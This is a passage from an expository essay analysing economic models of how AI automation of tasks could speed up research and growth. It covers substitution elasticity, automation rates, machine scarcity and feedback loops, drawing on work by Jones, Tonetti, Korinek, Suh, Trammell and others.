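The numbers change when AI also takes over tasks from people. If people keep a fraction q of the tasks they do now and machines are infinitely productive at everything else, the factor becomes

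[1 / (q × (1 − s))]^(1/(1 − sigma))

With the same s and sigma, automating a quarter of current human tasks makes progress four times as fast, and automating 90 percent makes it 225 times as fast. Benjamin Jones calls AI transformative if it speeds up progress tenfold, roughly what the Industrial Revolution did to economic growth. That requires automating about half of human research tasks, however intelligent the machines are. To reach a tenfold speedup with 60 percent of tasks automated, machines must become about a hundred times as productive as they are now. With 80 percent automated, they must become about ten times as productive. A data center full of geniuses would therefore fall short of a tenfold speedup in any field where people still had to do more than half of their current tasks outside the data center.

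Automation without better machines also has limited effects. If machines do half of the tasks for a third of the budget, letting equally good machines do all of them speeds up progress by a factor of 2.25. If the machines were only just cheap enough to be worth using, automating the remaining tasks would produce no gain.

All these figures use sigma = 0.5. Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones (2019) estimated sigma for hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found a value of about 0.5 in the median field. They inferred it from differences between human collaborators, so using it for AI assumes that machine tasks combine in the same way. More informal evidence comes from economics, where matrix calculations have sped up far more than understanding of the economy has, though Jones (2026) concedes in the talk *AI in Research & Development* that progress in economics is hard to measure.

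Fields differ mainly in how much of their work happens outside a computer. In pure mathematics and software design, nearly every task is cognitive, so a superintelligent machine could speed up progress enormously. Particle physics needs accelerators, and drug development needs tests in cells, animals and people. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, solved one important step in drug design, but most of the later steps are experimental. To quantify these differences, Benjamin Jones proposes breaking each field into tasks and measuring the cost and success of people and AI at each one. A simple average of the results would be misleading, because an error in 2 percent of a rocket's parts can destroy the rocket.

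The calculated speedups apply at the moment AI improves. In a field where phi is below 1, each speedup eventually fades, leaving the stock of ideas higher but growing no faster than it otherwise would. For the economy as a whole, with r = 1/3, even a 225-fold speedup would eventually leave the stock of ideas only about six times as high as otherwise. Bottlenecks between sectors also limit growth, so if drug research speeds up tenfold but construction research doesn't, slow progress in construction will hold back the overall economy.

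### What infinite productivity is worth when nothing else changes

In these calculations, the laboratory can spend its savings on the remaining bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti consider a stricter case for the whole economy, in which some tasks become infinitely productive while the amounts of all other tasks stay fixed.

The answer follows from the formula for combining tasks. When sigma is below 1 and markets are competitive, each task's share of total cost equals its share of the sum inside the brackets. If tasks with a combined cost share of s become infinitely abundant, their terms fall to zero and the sum shrinks to 1 − s of its former size. Raising it to the power sigma/(sigma − 1) gives

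new output / old output = (1/(1 − s))^(sigma/(1 − sigma))

Software makes up about 2 percent of American GDP. At sigma = 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise output by about 2 percent. In a 2026 lecture, Charles Jones turned this into a rule of thumb that an infinite amount of something raises GDP by its share of GDP. The rule holds only for small shares and for sigma near 0.5. At 0.3, the value that Jones and Tonetti prefer, the gain from software is 0.9 percent.

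In a larger case, they suppose that AI becomes infinitely productive at half of all paid work, or about a third of the economy. They report a gain of about 18 percent at sigma = 0.3 (the formula gives 19). The gain would be 50 percent at sigma = 0.5, and output would more than triple at 0.75. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports a later illustration by Charles Jones in which AI replaces half of all inputs to the economy and GDP rises by 19 percent, which matches the formula with sigma at 0.2. Much of the case for modest effects therefore depends on a low value of sigma.

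### When work is reorganized

The formula also assumes that nothing else changes, which is hard to accept if AI takes over a third of the economy. The people it replaced would presumably do other work. If they all moved to the jobs that people still did, and were equally good at them, the number of workers in those jobs would double. With sigma at 0.3 and the same amount of capital, the gain would then be 48 percent rather than 19 percent. For the same reason, infinitely productive machines doing tasks that account for a third of costs multiply research progress by 2.25 when the budget can move to other tasks, but multiply output by only 1.5 when nothing can move.

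Today's cost shares can also leave out tasks that would change. Software's 2 percent covers what people now pay for software. If free software led firms to redesign their work so that programs did what clerks or managers do today, those tasks would belong in s as well. The formula would still hold, but s would be larger than today's cost share.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, raises a more basic objection, that AI may change the parameters themselves. Firms have strong reasons to aim their research at whatever bottlenecks remain, and people may do those tasks with machines, so better machines would help there too. Most important for the long run, AI might also raise phi by making past discoveries easier to find and combine. If phi rose from −2 to −1, r would rise from 1/3 to 1/2, and long-run growth would be 50% faster even if machines never took over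 another task. Coey has only anecdotal evidence that this is happening.

Reorganization is slow, however. Rinehart (2026), in testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, cites the economic historian Paul David on the long delay before manufacturers built factories around the electric dynamo. Conversable Economist counts organizational and political change among the weak links that could hold AI back. Computers show how much can remain scarce even after firms have had decades to redesign their work. By Benjamin Jones's figures, the calculations a dollar buys have increased by a factor of about 10^17 over five decades, while economy-wide productivity has roughly tripled. But computers left most human tasks to people, so their record is a better guide to AI that automates only some tasks than to AI that eventually automates nearly all of them.

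## When machines are too scarce to take over the automated tasks

In the model of Aghion and colleagues, automating another task helps only while machines per automated task (K/b) exceed researchers per human task (S/m). With a fixed stock of machines, automation by itself eventually violates this condition, because each newly automated task lowers K/b and raises S/m.

### How far a fixed stock of machines goes

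Take 100 researchers, 1,000 machines and sigma = 0.5, so that research effort is again 1/(b²/K + m²/S).

| Share of tasks machines do | Machines per automated task | Researchers per human task | Research effort | Effort with unlimited machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2,000 | 200 | 364 | 400 |
| 75 percent | 1,333 | 400 | 842 | 1,600 |
| 90 percent | 1,111 | 1,000 | 1,099 | 10,000 |
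| 10/11 (about 91 percent) | 1,100 | 1,100 | 1,100 | 12,100 |

When machines do half the tasks, people are the bottleneck, and one more researcher adds as much to effort as 100 more machines. At 90 percent, one more researcher adds only as much as 1.2 machines, and effort is about a ninth of what unlimited machines would allow. At ten-elevenths, every task gets 1,100 units of work and a researcher adds exactly as much as a machine, so automating more tasks does not increase effort. If the laboratory had machines do 99 percent of the tasks and kept people off all of them, effort would fall to 1,019. Leaving some researchers on tasks that machines could do keeps effort at 1,100, the number of machines plus the number of researchers.

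Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, prove that in goods production this point always comes when the automated share of tasks reaches K/(K + L), where L is the number of workers. The equivalent threshold for research is K/(K + S). It doesn't depend on sigma, which measures how easily one task can substitute for another.

AI may be close to the threshold. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the stock of chips from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, could have run about 10 million virtual researchers in early 2026, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. With one machine per researcher, the threshold is 50 percent. Even if all those chips did only research, automating more than half of research tasks would add nothing, and research effort could at most double. However, many research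 tasks need much less computing than a brain uses, so the number of machines in the model's sense could be far larger. The stock of chips has also doubled about every ten months for six years. Five more years at that pace would bring it to 64 machines per researcher and raise the threshold to 98 percent.

### The limit on long-run growth

A growing stock of machines postpones the threshold, and if it grows fast enough, the economy never reaches it. How fast the stock grows depends on how the economy makes machines. Aghion and colleagues assume that people produce all goods with the help of ideas, so that output is A × L, and that a constant share of output goes into new machines. In the long run, the stock of machines then grows at the same rate as output, which is the growth rate of ideas plus n. This can be a reasonable approximation even when factories are full of machines. Trammell and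 Korinek use it for such an economy, as long as the machines are poor substitutes for the workers.

The constant-share result needs more than K/b above S/m. Research effort follows its ceiling, S × m^(−1/(1 − sigma)), only if machines outgrow that ceiling. With sigma = 0.5 the ceiling rises with 1/m², whereas researchers per human task rise only with 1/m. In general the ceiling grows at theta/(1 − sigma) + n, so machines stay abundant if

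growth rate of ideas + n > theta/(1 − sigma) + n

The two n's cancel. With abundant machines, the growth rate of ideas is r × (theta/(1 − sigma) + n), and substituting this gives

r × (theta/(1 − sigma) + n) > theta/(1 − sigma)

If r is below 1, this is the same as

theta/(1 − sigma) < r × n/(1 − r)

Suppose automation is faster than that. Machines then become the scarce input, and since they do nearly all the tasks by this time, research effort grows only as fast as their number. Writing g for the growth rate of ideas,

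g = r × (g + n), and therefore g = r × n/(1 − r)

Theta has dropped out. Once machines are scarce, faster automation does not raise long-run growth at all.

This limit follows from Aghion and colleagues' published equations in the few steps above, though they don't state it. It also agrees with a footnote in their chapter, where they write that machines stay abundant if, for example, phi is above zero. Because they set lambda to 1, phi above zero means r above 1, and the condition then holds for every theta. The footnote doesn't cover negative values of phi, which include the one for the US economy. For negative values, the constant-share formula works only if the population grows and automation is slow.

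With r = 1/3 and population growth of 1 percent a year, the limit on theta/(1 − sigma) is 0.5 percent. At sigma = 0.5, the limit on theta is therefore 0.25 percent.

| Share of remaining tasks that machines take over each year | Long-run growth of ideas with unlimited machines | Long-run growth if machines come out of output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 percent | 0.33 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 0.4 percent | 0.4 percent |
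| 0.25 percent | 0.5 percent | 0.5 percent |
| 1 percent | 1 percent | 0.5 percent |
| 3 percent | 2.3 percent | 0.5 percent |
| 10 percent | 7 percent | 0.5 percent |

Between 0.25 and 0.5 percent, each newly automated task still raises research effort a little, but the long-run growth rate no longer depends on theta. Above 0.5 percent, researchers eventually go back to doing some of the tasks that machines could do.

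Jones and Tonetti estimated theta at 1.7 percent a year for American private business, well above these limits. At their preferred sigma of 0.3, theta/(1 − sigma) is 2.4 percent, nearly five times the limit. The constant-share formula would then give long-run growth in ideas of 1.1 percent a year, but growth would be only 0.5 percent if the machines have to come out of output.

Machines can take a long time to become scarce if the economy starts with many of them. Suppose machines take over 3 percent of the remaining tasks a year, with sigma = 0.5. Over a century, the ceiling on effort per researcher rises about 400-fold. Even if ideas grew as fast as they would with unlimited machines, output per person, and with it the number of machines per researcher, would rise only 5.4-fold. The economy would therefore have to start with about 75 machines per researcher to keep machines from being the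 tighter limit in year 100. For arithmetic, one computer already provides many times that capacity. For work that takes as much computing as a human brain, the figure of 10 million virtual researchers suggests that the world is still far from having 75 machines per researcher.

### Automating all of research and nothing else

Trammell and Korinek reach the same ceiling by assuming that machines can replace people in all research, while producing goods still requires workers. The growth rate then rises from r × n to r × n/(1 − r), or from n/3 to n/2 with r = 1/3. Fully automating research therefore produces no more long-run growth than automating 0.25% of the remaining tasks each year would when sigma = 0.5.

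The reason is a feedback loop that weakens with each round. One percent more ideas means 1 percent more output, which pays for 1 percent more machines. The added machines do 1 percent more research, which in the long run adds a third of a percent to the stock of ideas. The next round adds a ninth of a percent, and so on. Together, the rounds multiply the original gain by 1/(1 − r), which is 1.5 when r is one third. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, call a loop in which higher output finances further research an economic feedback loop.

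The loop amplifies growth from other sources, and the only other source in this model is population growth. Trammell and Korinek conclude that with a constant population, automating research alone would not sustain exponential growth at r = 1/3. Growth would still decline, but more slowly. If lambda is 1, phi is −2 and ideas initially grow by 1 percent a year, growth under fully automated research falls to 0.5 percent after 50 years and to 0.25 percent after 150. With a constant number of human researchers, growth would reach those rates after 33 and 100 years. This is a serious problem for the idea that automation can replace a growing research workforce, because the machines also have to grow in number, and building them takes workers.

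But the ceiling is very sensitive to r. If the population grows by 1 percent a year, the ceiling is 0.5 percent a year at r = 1/3, 1.5 percent at r = 0.6 and 9 percent at r = 0.9. When r is above 1, each round of the loop is stronger than the one before, so there is no ceiling, and the constant-share formula holds for any theta. In the earlier example with r = 2 and a constant number of researchers, machines grow by 2 percent a year and effective effort by only 1 percent, so machines become more plentiful relative to what research needs.

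The estimate of 1/3 comes from research by people, and Trammell and Korinek give several reasons why r might be higher for machines. The average ability of researchers may have fallen as a larger share of the population went into research, which would make the returns to research look lower than they are. They cite a 2024 study by Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu that corrects for this and puts r at about 3/5. A laboratory that runs copies of its best model would not have this problem. Machines may also lose less to duplication and poor coordination, because extra computing can go into one larger system, while extra people have separate brains that exchange information slowly. And if ideas get harder to find partly because a person can't keep many earlier ideas in mind at once, larger models may be less affected. These are reasonable guesses about research by machines, which hardly exists yet.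 Only the correction for ability has a numerical estimate, 3/5, which is still well below 1.

### Cheaper machines

The ceiling of 0.5 percent assumes that a given amount of output always buys the same number of machines. For computers this has been wildly wrong. Suppose that the research capacity the economy can buy with a unit of output rises at a constant rate q. The stock of machines, measured by the work it can do, then grows at g + n + q, and the ceiling becomes

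g = r × (n + q)/(1 − r)

With r = 1/3, n = 1 percent and q = 10 percent, that is 5.5 percent a year instead of 0.5 percent. The constant-share formula also holds over a much wider range, for values of theta/(1 − sigma) up to (r × n + q)/(1 − r), which is 15.5 percent with the same numbers.

At Jones and Tonetti's pace of automation and value of sigma, machines stay abundant if q is at least 1.3 percent, or 1.6 percent with a constant population. Fairly modest progress in making machines cheaper would therefore let automation replace growth in the number of researchers.

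According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, the performance of AI chips per dollar has grown by about 49 percent a year. In constant dollars, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at its 2016 launch, but it performs about 200 times as well. If this pace continued and research needed only chips, there would be enough machines to sustain any rate of automation seen so far.

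Besides chips, laboratories need microscopes, reactors and buildings, which get cheaper much more slowly. When sigma is below 1, the automated tasks whose equipment improves most slowly eventually limit the rest, so the relevant long-run q is closer to the q for that equipment than to the q for chips.

Making chips cheaper also takes research, and that research has become increasingly expensive, as the case of Moore's law showed. Treating q as a constant assumes that chip research keeps pace. Automation might allow it to, but then q depends on the research effort it is used to explain, and holding it constant is no longer a neutral assumption.

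Trammell and Korinek raise the possibility that research also needs information that only real economic activity generates, such as what engineers learn from running a factory or what AI developers learn from recording how people do their jobs. If this information is essential and grows in proportion to output, faster chips would not produce more of it. The scarce input would then grow at g + n, as machines do in the simple model, and the ceiling would return to r × n/(1 − r) however cheap computing became. Even as a possibility, this is a good reason to treat the 5.5 percent with caution.

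Renting computing power became more expensive in 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026) reported in April that the price of time on Nvidia chips had risen by about 48 percent in recent months. Vlad Galabov, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, blamed shortages of electricity, memory and chip-making capacity. OpenAI had scaled back its video generator, Sora, to free computing for its main services. Later in the year, Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported that the rent for Nvidia's H200 chip was up 160 percent since January, and that even the six-year-old A100 cost more than at the start of the year. A laboratory's budget can therefore buy less computing in some years, even during a long decline in its cost. These are prices for existing chips during a surge in demand, so they do not show that new chips have stopped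 improving, and high rents give firms a reason to build more capacity.

### The surge before the ceiling

The ceiling applies to the long run, and growth could be fast for decades before then. The United States spent about $0.5 trillion on information processing equipment in 2024, less than 2 percent of GDP, and only part of that equipment does research. Trammell and Korinek argue that research effort could therefore increase greatly before the need for workers to build the machines limits it.

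Suppose research in the model is fully automated, ideas grow at the long-run rate of 0.5 percent a year, and the number of research machines per unit of output then suddenly rises tenfold. With the same values of phi and lambda as before, the growth of ideas jumps to 5 percent a year. It falls to 2.5 percent after 12 years and is still 1 percent, twice the long-run rate, after 59 years. The stock of ideas ends up 3.2 times as high as it would have been without the extra machines, a gain equal to 58 years of growth at 2 percent. In practice the machines would arrive gradually, so growth would peak lower and the surge would last longer.

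Some of this shift toward computing is already under way. Nvidia's stock of chips has been growing by about 130 percent a year. Performance per dollar has improved by 49 percent a year, which accounts for only about half of that growth on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest presumably comes from higher spending, which can't outgrow the economy indefinitely. If spending on chips grew only as fast as output, computing power would still grow quickly, but much more slowly than in the past six years.

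A surge might also last long enough to remove the ceiling, which exists because people are still needed to make goods, including machines. Trammell and Korinek expect faster research to end that need sooner, partly by improving robots. Robots would also become worth buying even if their price never fell, because new ideas raise wages, and at a high enough wage a robot that can do a worker's job is cheaper than the worker. Trammell and Korinek argue that the large acceleration from automated research would be temporary if only research were automated, but could be permanent in practice because it hastens the automation of everything else.

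The argument assumes that machines will be able to do all production work at some finite cost, which seems likely, and that they will arrive before the surge fades, which is harder to judge. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate*, a qualitative analysis, estimates about an 80 percent chance that a feedback loop through chip production would by itself sustain accelerating AI progress, and about a 65 percent chance that a loop through better chip technology alone would do so. If machines could build more machines without a growing number of workers, the stock of machines would no longer have to grow at the rate of ideas plus n, and the calculation that limits growth to 0.5 percent would no longer apply.

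## Two models of what sets the pace of automation

Aghion and colleagues assume that theta, the share of remaining tasks automated each year, is constant, but they don't explain why. If theta fell over time, growth would fade, and if it rose, growth would speed up. In Korinek and Suh's model, the pace of automation depends on how much computation each task needs, while in Jones and Tonetti's it depends on what machines cost compared with people. Both models need an assumption about the hardest tasks, which no machine has done yet, to get a constant theta.

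### Ranking tasks by the computation they need

Korinek and Suh divide work into tasks much smaller than those in a job description. An economist who teaches a course has to recall theories, put them in order, answer questions and notice when students look lost. Machines need different amounts of computation for different tasks. Adding two numbers takes a basic computer one operation, while walking across uneven ground takes a vast number, an example of Moravec's paradox. At any moment, machines can do the tasks that need less computation than some threshold, and only people can do the rest. The threshold rises at a constant rate, as computing power has under Moore's law.

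How many tasks the threshold passes each year depends on how the remaining tasks are distributed above it. Suppose that of all tasks needing more than a certain amount of computation, 97 percent need more than twice that amount, and that this is true whatever amount one starts from. Each doubling of the threshold then lets machines take over 3 percent of the remaining tasks, no matter how many they do already. Statisticians call this a Pareto distribution, and they also use it to describe large fortunes. If k is its exponent and the threshold is a multiple of the simplest task's complexity, then

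m = threshold^(−k)

By the rule for powers, m shrinks at k times the rate at which the threshold grows, so

theta = k × growth rate of the threshold

This is constant if the threshold grows at a constant rate. A low k means that many tasks are extremely complex, which makes automation slow. For example, if the threshold grows by 35 percent a year, as the number of transistors on a chip did, then a theta of 1.7 percent requires a k of only about 0.05. With that k, a thousandfold increase in computing power would leave people with 71 percent of the tasks they do now. But Korinek and Suh also point to the computation used to train leading AI systems, which by 2024 had been doubling about every six months for a decade. If the threshold followed that trend, the same k would give a theta of nearly 7 percent.

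This explanation replaces the assumption of a constant share with two others. Korinek and Suh chose a Pareto distribution of task complexity to reproduce the constant share of Aghion and colleagues, and they give no measurements of how complex tasks are. They also take the growth of the threshold as given, although Moore's law required ever more chip researchers. If the number of these researchers stayed constant, the threshold would probably rise more and more slowly, and theta would fall. The model therefore can't show whether automation could replace a growing research workforce.

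Korinek and Suh contrast this with a case in which complexity has an upper limit. The human brain can do only a finite amount of computation, so there must be a most complex task that people can do. A threshold that keeps rising will pass it at a finite date. In their simulations of this case, machines take over the same number of tasks each year until none are left. If that takes 20 years, machines take over 5 percent of the remaining tasks in the first year, 10 percent in the eleventh and 50 percent in the nineteenth.

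The argument from the brain is hard to dispute for the distant future, but we can infer little from it about the next few decades, because the tasks below the limit could still follow a Pareto distribution over a very wide range. Theta would then stay constant for a long time and rise only as automation neared the limit. People may also decide to keep some jobs for themselves, such as priest, judge and lawmaker. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" but doubt that all of them would last. If machines proved clearly fairer than human judges, leaving verdicts to people would be hard to defend.

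Newly created human tasks could stop the fall of m. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo (2018) observed that innovation regularly creates such tasks. If new tasks equal to 0.1 percent of the whole list appeared each year while theta was 1.7 percent, the human share would level off at about 6 percent. Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs only recombine old tasks. In their example, a prompt engineer, who writes instructions for AI systems, still drafts a text, reads the result and decides whether to try again.

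### What each case does to output and wages

Korinek and Suh then simulate the production of goods. These simulations include no new ideas, so growth comes only from automation and from saving, which pays for more machines. Sigma is 0.5, and people initially do 39 percent of the tasks.

| Pace of automation | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks a year | Grows about 2 percent a year | Rise almost as fast as output |
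| Machines can do everything after 20 years | Growth eventually reaches 18 percent a year | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Machines can do everything after 5 years | The same, but sooner | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Machines quickly take over many tasks, but a long tail of hard ones remains | Jumps, then grows more slowly | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

The 2 percent in the first row is theta/(1 − sigma), as in the model of Aghion and colleagues. The 18 percent comes from assuming that a machine produces half its own value in output every year, along with assumptions about saving and depreciation, and is not a forecast.

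With these numbers, wages keep rising under a constant theta only if theta is below 18 percent. When theta is no more than 9 percent, wages grow at twice theta. Above 9 percent, the economy cannot build machines quickly enough to keep up with automation, so wage growth declines as theta increases and reaches zero at 18 percent. Between 9 and 18 percent, wages grow more slowly than output, so workers' share of income must shrink toward zero. (Korinek and Suh write that it approaches one, which appears to be a slip.) Above 18 percent, wages fall to what a machine earns for the same work.

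A government that cared only about wage growth would therefore hold theta at 9 percent. In the 20-year scenario, this policy would change almost nothing before year 14. After that, wages would keep growing instead of collapsing, but the economy would eventually lose nearly all the output it could have had.

Inputs in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, also change the result. When Korinek and Suh add one with a 10 percent share of output, wages peak after about 10 years, even if only a constant share of the remaining tasks is automated each year. After about 25 years, human labor is no longer scarcer than machines. Saving can't prevent this, because each additional machine has less of the fixed input to work with and so adds less to output. The simulation leaves out new ideas, which might offset the shortage.

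Automation can also lag behind what machines are able to do. If an advance makes many tasks automatable at once, people keep doing some of them until the economy has built the chips to take over. A measured theta would rise later and more smoothly than the threshold.

k could be different for research. Korinek and Suh allow research tasks to have their own distribution of complexity and suggest that they may need more computation on average. If more of them lie far out in the tail, k is lower for research than for goods production, and the same progress in computing gives a lower theta. There are no estimates of k for either research or goods production.

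### When machines become cheaper than people

A machine that can do a task may still be too expensive to use. In Jones and Tonetti's model, cost decides which tasks machines do. (The account here follows version 0.4, dated March 29, 2026, the latest complete text.) A firm gives a task to machines if

machine's rent / machine's output < worker's wage / worker's output

Suppose a machine rents for $30 an hour and does three units of a task per hour, so each unit costs $10. A worker who earns $40 an hour and does five units costs only $8 a unit, so the firm keeps the worker. The firm will switch to the machine if the machine improves to four units an hour, which cuts its cost to $7.50 a unit, or if the wage rises to $55, which raises the worker's cost to $11 a unit. Better machines and higher wages can therefore both lead to automation.

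In the model, 1 percent more ideas makes machines 4.1 percent more productive at their tasks but people only 0.5 percent more productive. Jones and Tonetti chose the first number so that machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as in their estimates for American private business since 1950. They chose the second by "introspection". That number seems plausible, since a college graduate without a computer is probably not much better at inverting matrices today than in 1950.

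New ideas in turn depend on output, because the economy spends a constant share of it on research. Automating the production of goods therefore also automates research. The model has no separate list of research tasks.

To find theta, one also needs to know how much worse machines are at each successive task. Jones and Tonetti rank tasks by how well they suit machines. As the human share gets small, a machine's productivity relative to a person's falls in proportion to m^mu, where mu is about 3.9. (The paper gives 3.46, but its other results match 3.93, the value it lists for a neighboring parameter, so the two have probably changed places.) Whenever the human share halves, the next task is one at which machines are 15 times less productive relative to people. Better machines and higher wages have to make up for this before firms will automate it. When the shares of income are stable, wages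 relative to machine rents grow as fast as capital per worker, so

theta = (extra improvement of machines over people + growth of capital per worker) / mu

If capital per worker grows by 2 percent a year, this gives (3.6 + 2)/3.93, or about 1.4 percent a year.

Jones and Tonetti's formula for theta has the same form as Korinek and Suh's. In Korinek and Suh, theta is k times the growth rate of the computing threshold, while in Jones and Tonetti it is 1/mu (about 0.25) times the growth rate of machines' cost advantage. Both papers assume a Pareto tail, but for different measures of how hard a task is to automate. Jones and Tonetti explain how fast the frontier moves, which Korinek and Suh take as given.

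The tail is still an assumption. Jones and Tonetti fit their curve to the years from 1950 to 2023, but the long-run result depends on tasks that people still do, and they say the historical data do not show how those tasks will behave.

The pace of automation could also depend on data. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) studies automation that relies on it. If the necessary data came mainly from people doing the work, theta might fall as fewer people did it, though machines also produce records that could be used to train later machines.

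### Measuring past automation with a language model

No statistical agency records what share of tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research to estimate it for each industry. Each industry has a list of 100 to 150 tasks that existed throughout the period and that people could in principle do. The language model gave the percentage of each task that was automated in roughly each decade. The automated share of the industry, b, is the simple average of these percentages over all its tasks.

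The results imply the following rates for private business as a whole. Each is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the old human share to the new one, divided by the number of years.

| Period | Human share at start and end | Calculation | Share of remaining tasks automated each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1975 | 67 and 45 percent | ln(0.67/0.45)/25 | 1.6 percent |
| 1975–2000 | 45 and 28 percent | ln(0.45/0.28)/25 | 1.9 percent |
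| 2000–2023 | 28 and 19 percent | ln(0.28/0.19)/23 | 1.7 percent |

This is remarkably steady for a period in which computing went from punched cards to language models. But small errors in b make a big difference when the human share is low. If machines did 78 percent of tasks in 2023 rather than 81, the last rate would be 1.0 percent, and if they did 84 percent, it would be 2.4 percent. Probably no one can judge the automation of an entire economy to within 3 percentage points, so the figures can't show that theta was constant, though they suggest it didn't change by a factor of ten.

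Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic". They plan to refine the instructions and repeat the exercise many times to obtain error margins, but version 0.4 has none. The printed instructions to the model for the car industry still mention "the fraction of farms" that had automated a task, evidently left over from the agricultural version. This mistake may not have affected the results, but it shows that the method is still an early draft.

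The choice of tasks also affects the answer. Every task had to exist in 1950, so the lists leave out newer work, such as repairing computers. If people do much of that work, the lists overstate how far m has fallen. Under Jones and Tonetti's broad definition of tasks, computer repair could count as maintaining equipment, but then the result depends on how broadly the language model defined each task.

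Above all, these figures cover the whole private business sector, and research is only a tiny part of it. Rates within the sector range from 1.6 percent a year in retail to 3.2 percent in software and 4.2 percent in computers, and the software rate has risen considerably over time. Theta for research could lie anywhere in this range or outside it, and research has no comparable data series apart from what AI laboratories report about their own work.

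### Why automation speeds up in the simulations

Jones and Tonetti simulate the model from 2020 onward, assuming that machines improve either at their past rate in private business or, throughout the economy, at their past rate in the computer industry. For each assumption, they consider three long-run outcomes. Machines may eventually do every task (full automation), a few percent of tasks may stay human forever (incomplete automation), or the human share may shrink toward zero without reaching it (asymptotic automation). Asymptotic automation is their baseline and the only one of the three that resembles the constant-share model.

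| | Machines improve as in private business | Machines improve as in computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people in yearly improvement | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth in income per person at the start | 2.0 percent | 4.2 percent |
| Growth later on | 2.5 percent by 2075 | Over 6 percent by 2030, almost 10 percent by 2040 |
| Full automation | Growth explodes, but only after 2095 | Infinite income before 2060 |
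| Asymptotic automation | Growth slowly approaches 19 percent | Infinite income before 2060 |
| Incomplete automation | Growth eventually falls to a low rate | Growth eventually falls to a low rate |

With incomplete automation, growth is eventually limited by how fast people improve at the tasks they keep, which is 0.5 percent a year at the start. Capital's share of income falls to zero because machines become so abundant that people pay little for their work. With full automation, capital's share rises to 100 percent, and in the asymptotic case it stays at about 36 percent. Infinite income is impossible, so a prediction of it means that growth in the model becomes so fast that limits the model leaves out, such as energy, would take over.

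In the baseline, theta rises because it depends on growth. More automation raises output, which funds more research and more machines. New ideas improve the machines, and capital per worker grows faster, so firms automate a larger share of the remaining tasks the next year. Theta can stay constant only once growth is constant. With the private business numbers, growth levels off at 19 percent, and theta is then 11 percent a year rather than 1.4 percent.

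The strength of this loop can be written as one number, G, the percentage by which income per person eventually rises when total output rises by 1 percent. One percent more output yields a third of a percent more ideas, since r = 1/3. Each percent of new ideas raises income per person by 0.5 percent through more productive people and by about 2.4 percent through better machines and the capital that follows from them. Multiplying gives a G of about 0.95. In the long run, then,

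growth of income per person = G × (growth of income per person + n)

and with population growth of 1 percent a year, the solution is 19 percent. The equation has the same form as the one for an economy in which machines do all the research but people still make the goods. There, r stood in the place of G, and growth could not exceed 0.5 percent. The difference arises because machines now take over the production of goods too, so building more machines takes less and less human work.

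As long as G is below 1, automation cannot replace a growing research workforce forever. With a constant population, the only steady solution is zero growth, and theta falls to zero along with it. But 2 percent growth would take roughly 950 years to halve at a G of 0.95, and about 200 years at a G of 0.8. For practical purposes, automation at that pace would be a very good substitute for population growth, provided that machines keep advancing into the tail.

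This conclusion depends heavily on the exact value of G. If r were 0.35 instead of 0.33, with everything else the same, G would reach 1 and growth would explode even in the private business setting. Estimates of r are far less precise than that. With computers, G is about 2.1, so modest changes in r would change when growth explodes but not whether it does.

The slow acceleration up to 2075 might also come from the fading of a drag on growth. Jones and Tonetti need this drag, of 0.6 percentage points a year, to match past growth, and it might reflect a worsening allocation of resources or people getting worse at their tasks. In the simulations, it gradually disappears. Growth rises by only 0.5 points by 2075, so the fading drag could explain much of the increase, and feedback from automation might explain rather little. If the drag persisted, growth might hardly accelerate at all during this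 period.

The numbers are still changing. In January, Jones and Tonetti put machines' lead over people at 5 percentage points a year or more in every sector. By March the minimum was 3, though the January measure was slightly different. Jones's February slides contain only one path, based on past patterns. By his May slides, the computer setting had become "Moore's Law Everywhere" and growth reached 13 percent, a level that Bayesian Investor dates to 2040. The slower path barely changed between March and May.

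### Disputes over sigma, speed and history

Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040 and argues that Jones and Tonetti's slow growth comes almost entirely from sigma, which was 0.2 in the version under discussion, rather than from their rate of automation. Jones and Tonetti varied sigma and the rate of automation only in their account of past growth, not in the simulations. However, they give a rough formula for G,

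G = (0.5 + theta/(1 − sigma)) / 3

where theta is the initial rate in percent, 0.5 is the yearly improvement of people and 3 is the initial growth of total output.

| Initial theta | G if sigma = 0.1 | G if sigma = 0.3 | G if sigma = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 percent (half the measured rate) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 1.7 percent (private business) | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 4 percent (computers) | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.8 |

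Growth explodes when G is above 1. Sigma matters most at the measured rate for private business, where raising it from 0.3 to 0.5 is enough to make growth explode. At half that rate, or at the rate for computers, no value of sigma in the table changes the outcome. The pace of automation is therefore at least as important as sigma. This contradicts Bayesian Investor's explanation of slow growth but is consistent with the same post's focus on the pace.

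The robustness checks on past growth offer limited reassurance. With sigma at 0.1, machines still improve at least 2.2 points a year faster than people in private business. But if Deep Research overestimated the rate of automation by a factor of two, that minimum falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. The whole simulation depends on machines improving faster than people. If their lead were really that small, most past growth in the model would come from something other than better machines, and there would be little reason to expect the loop to speed up.

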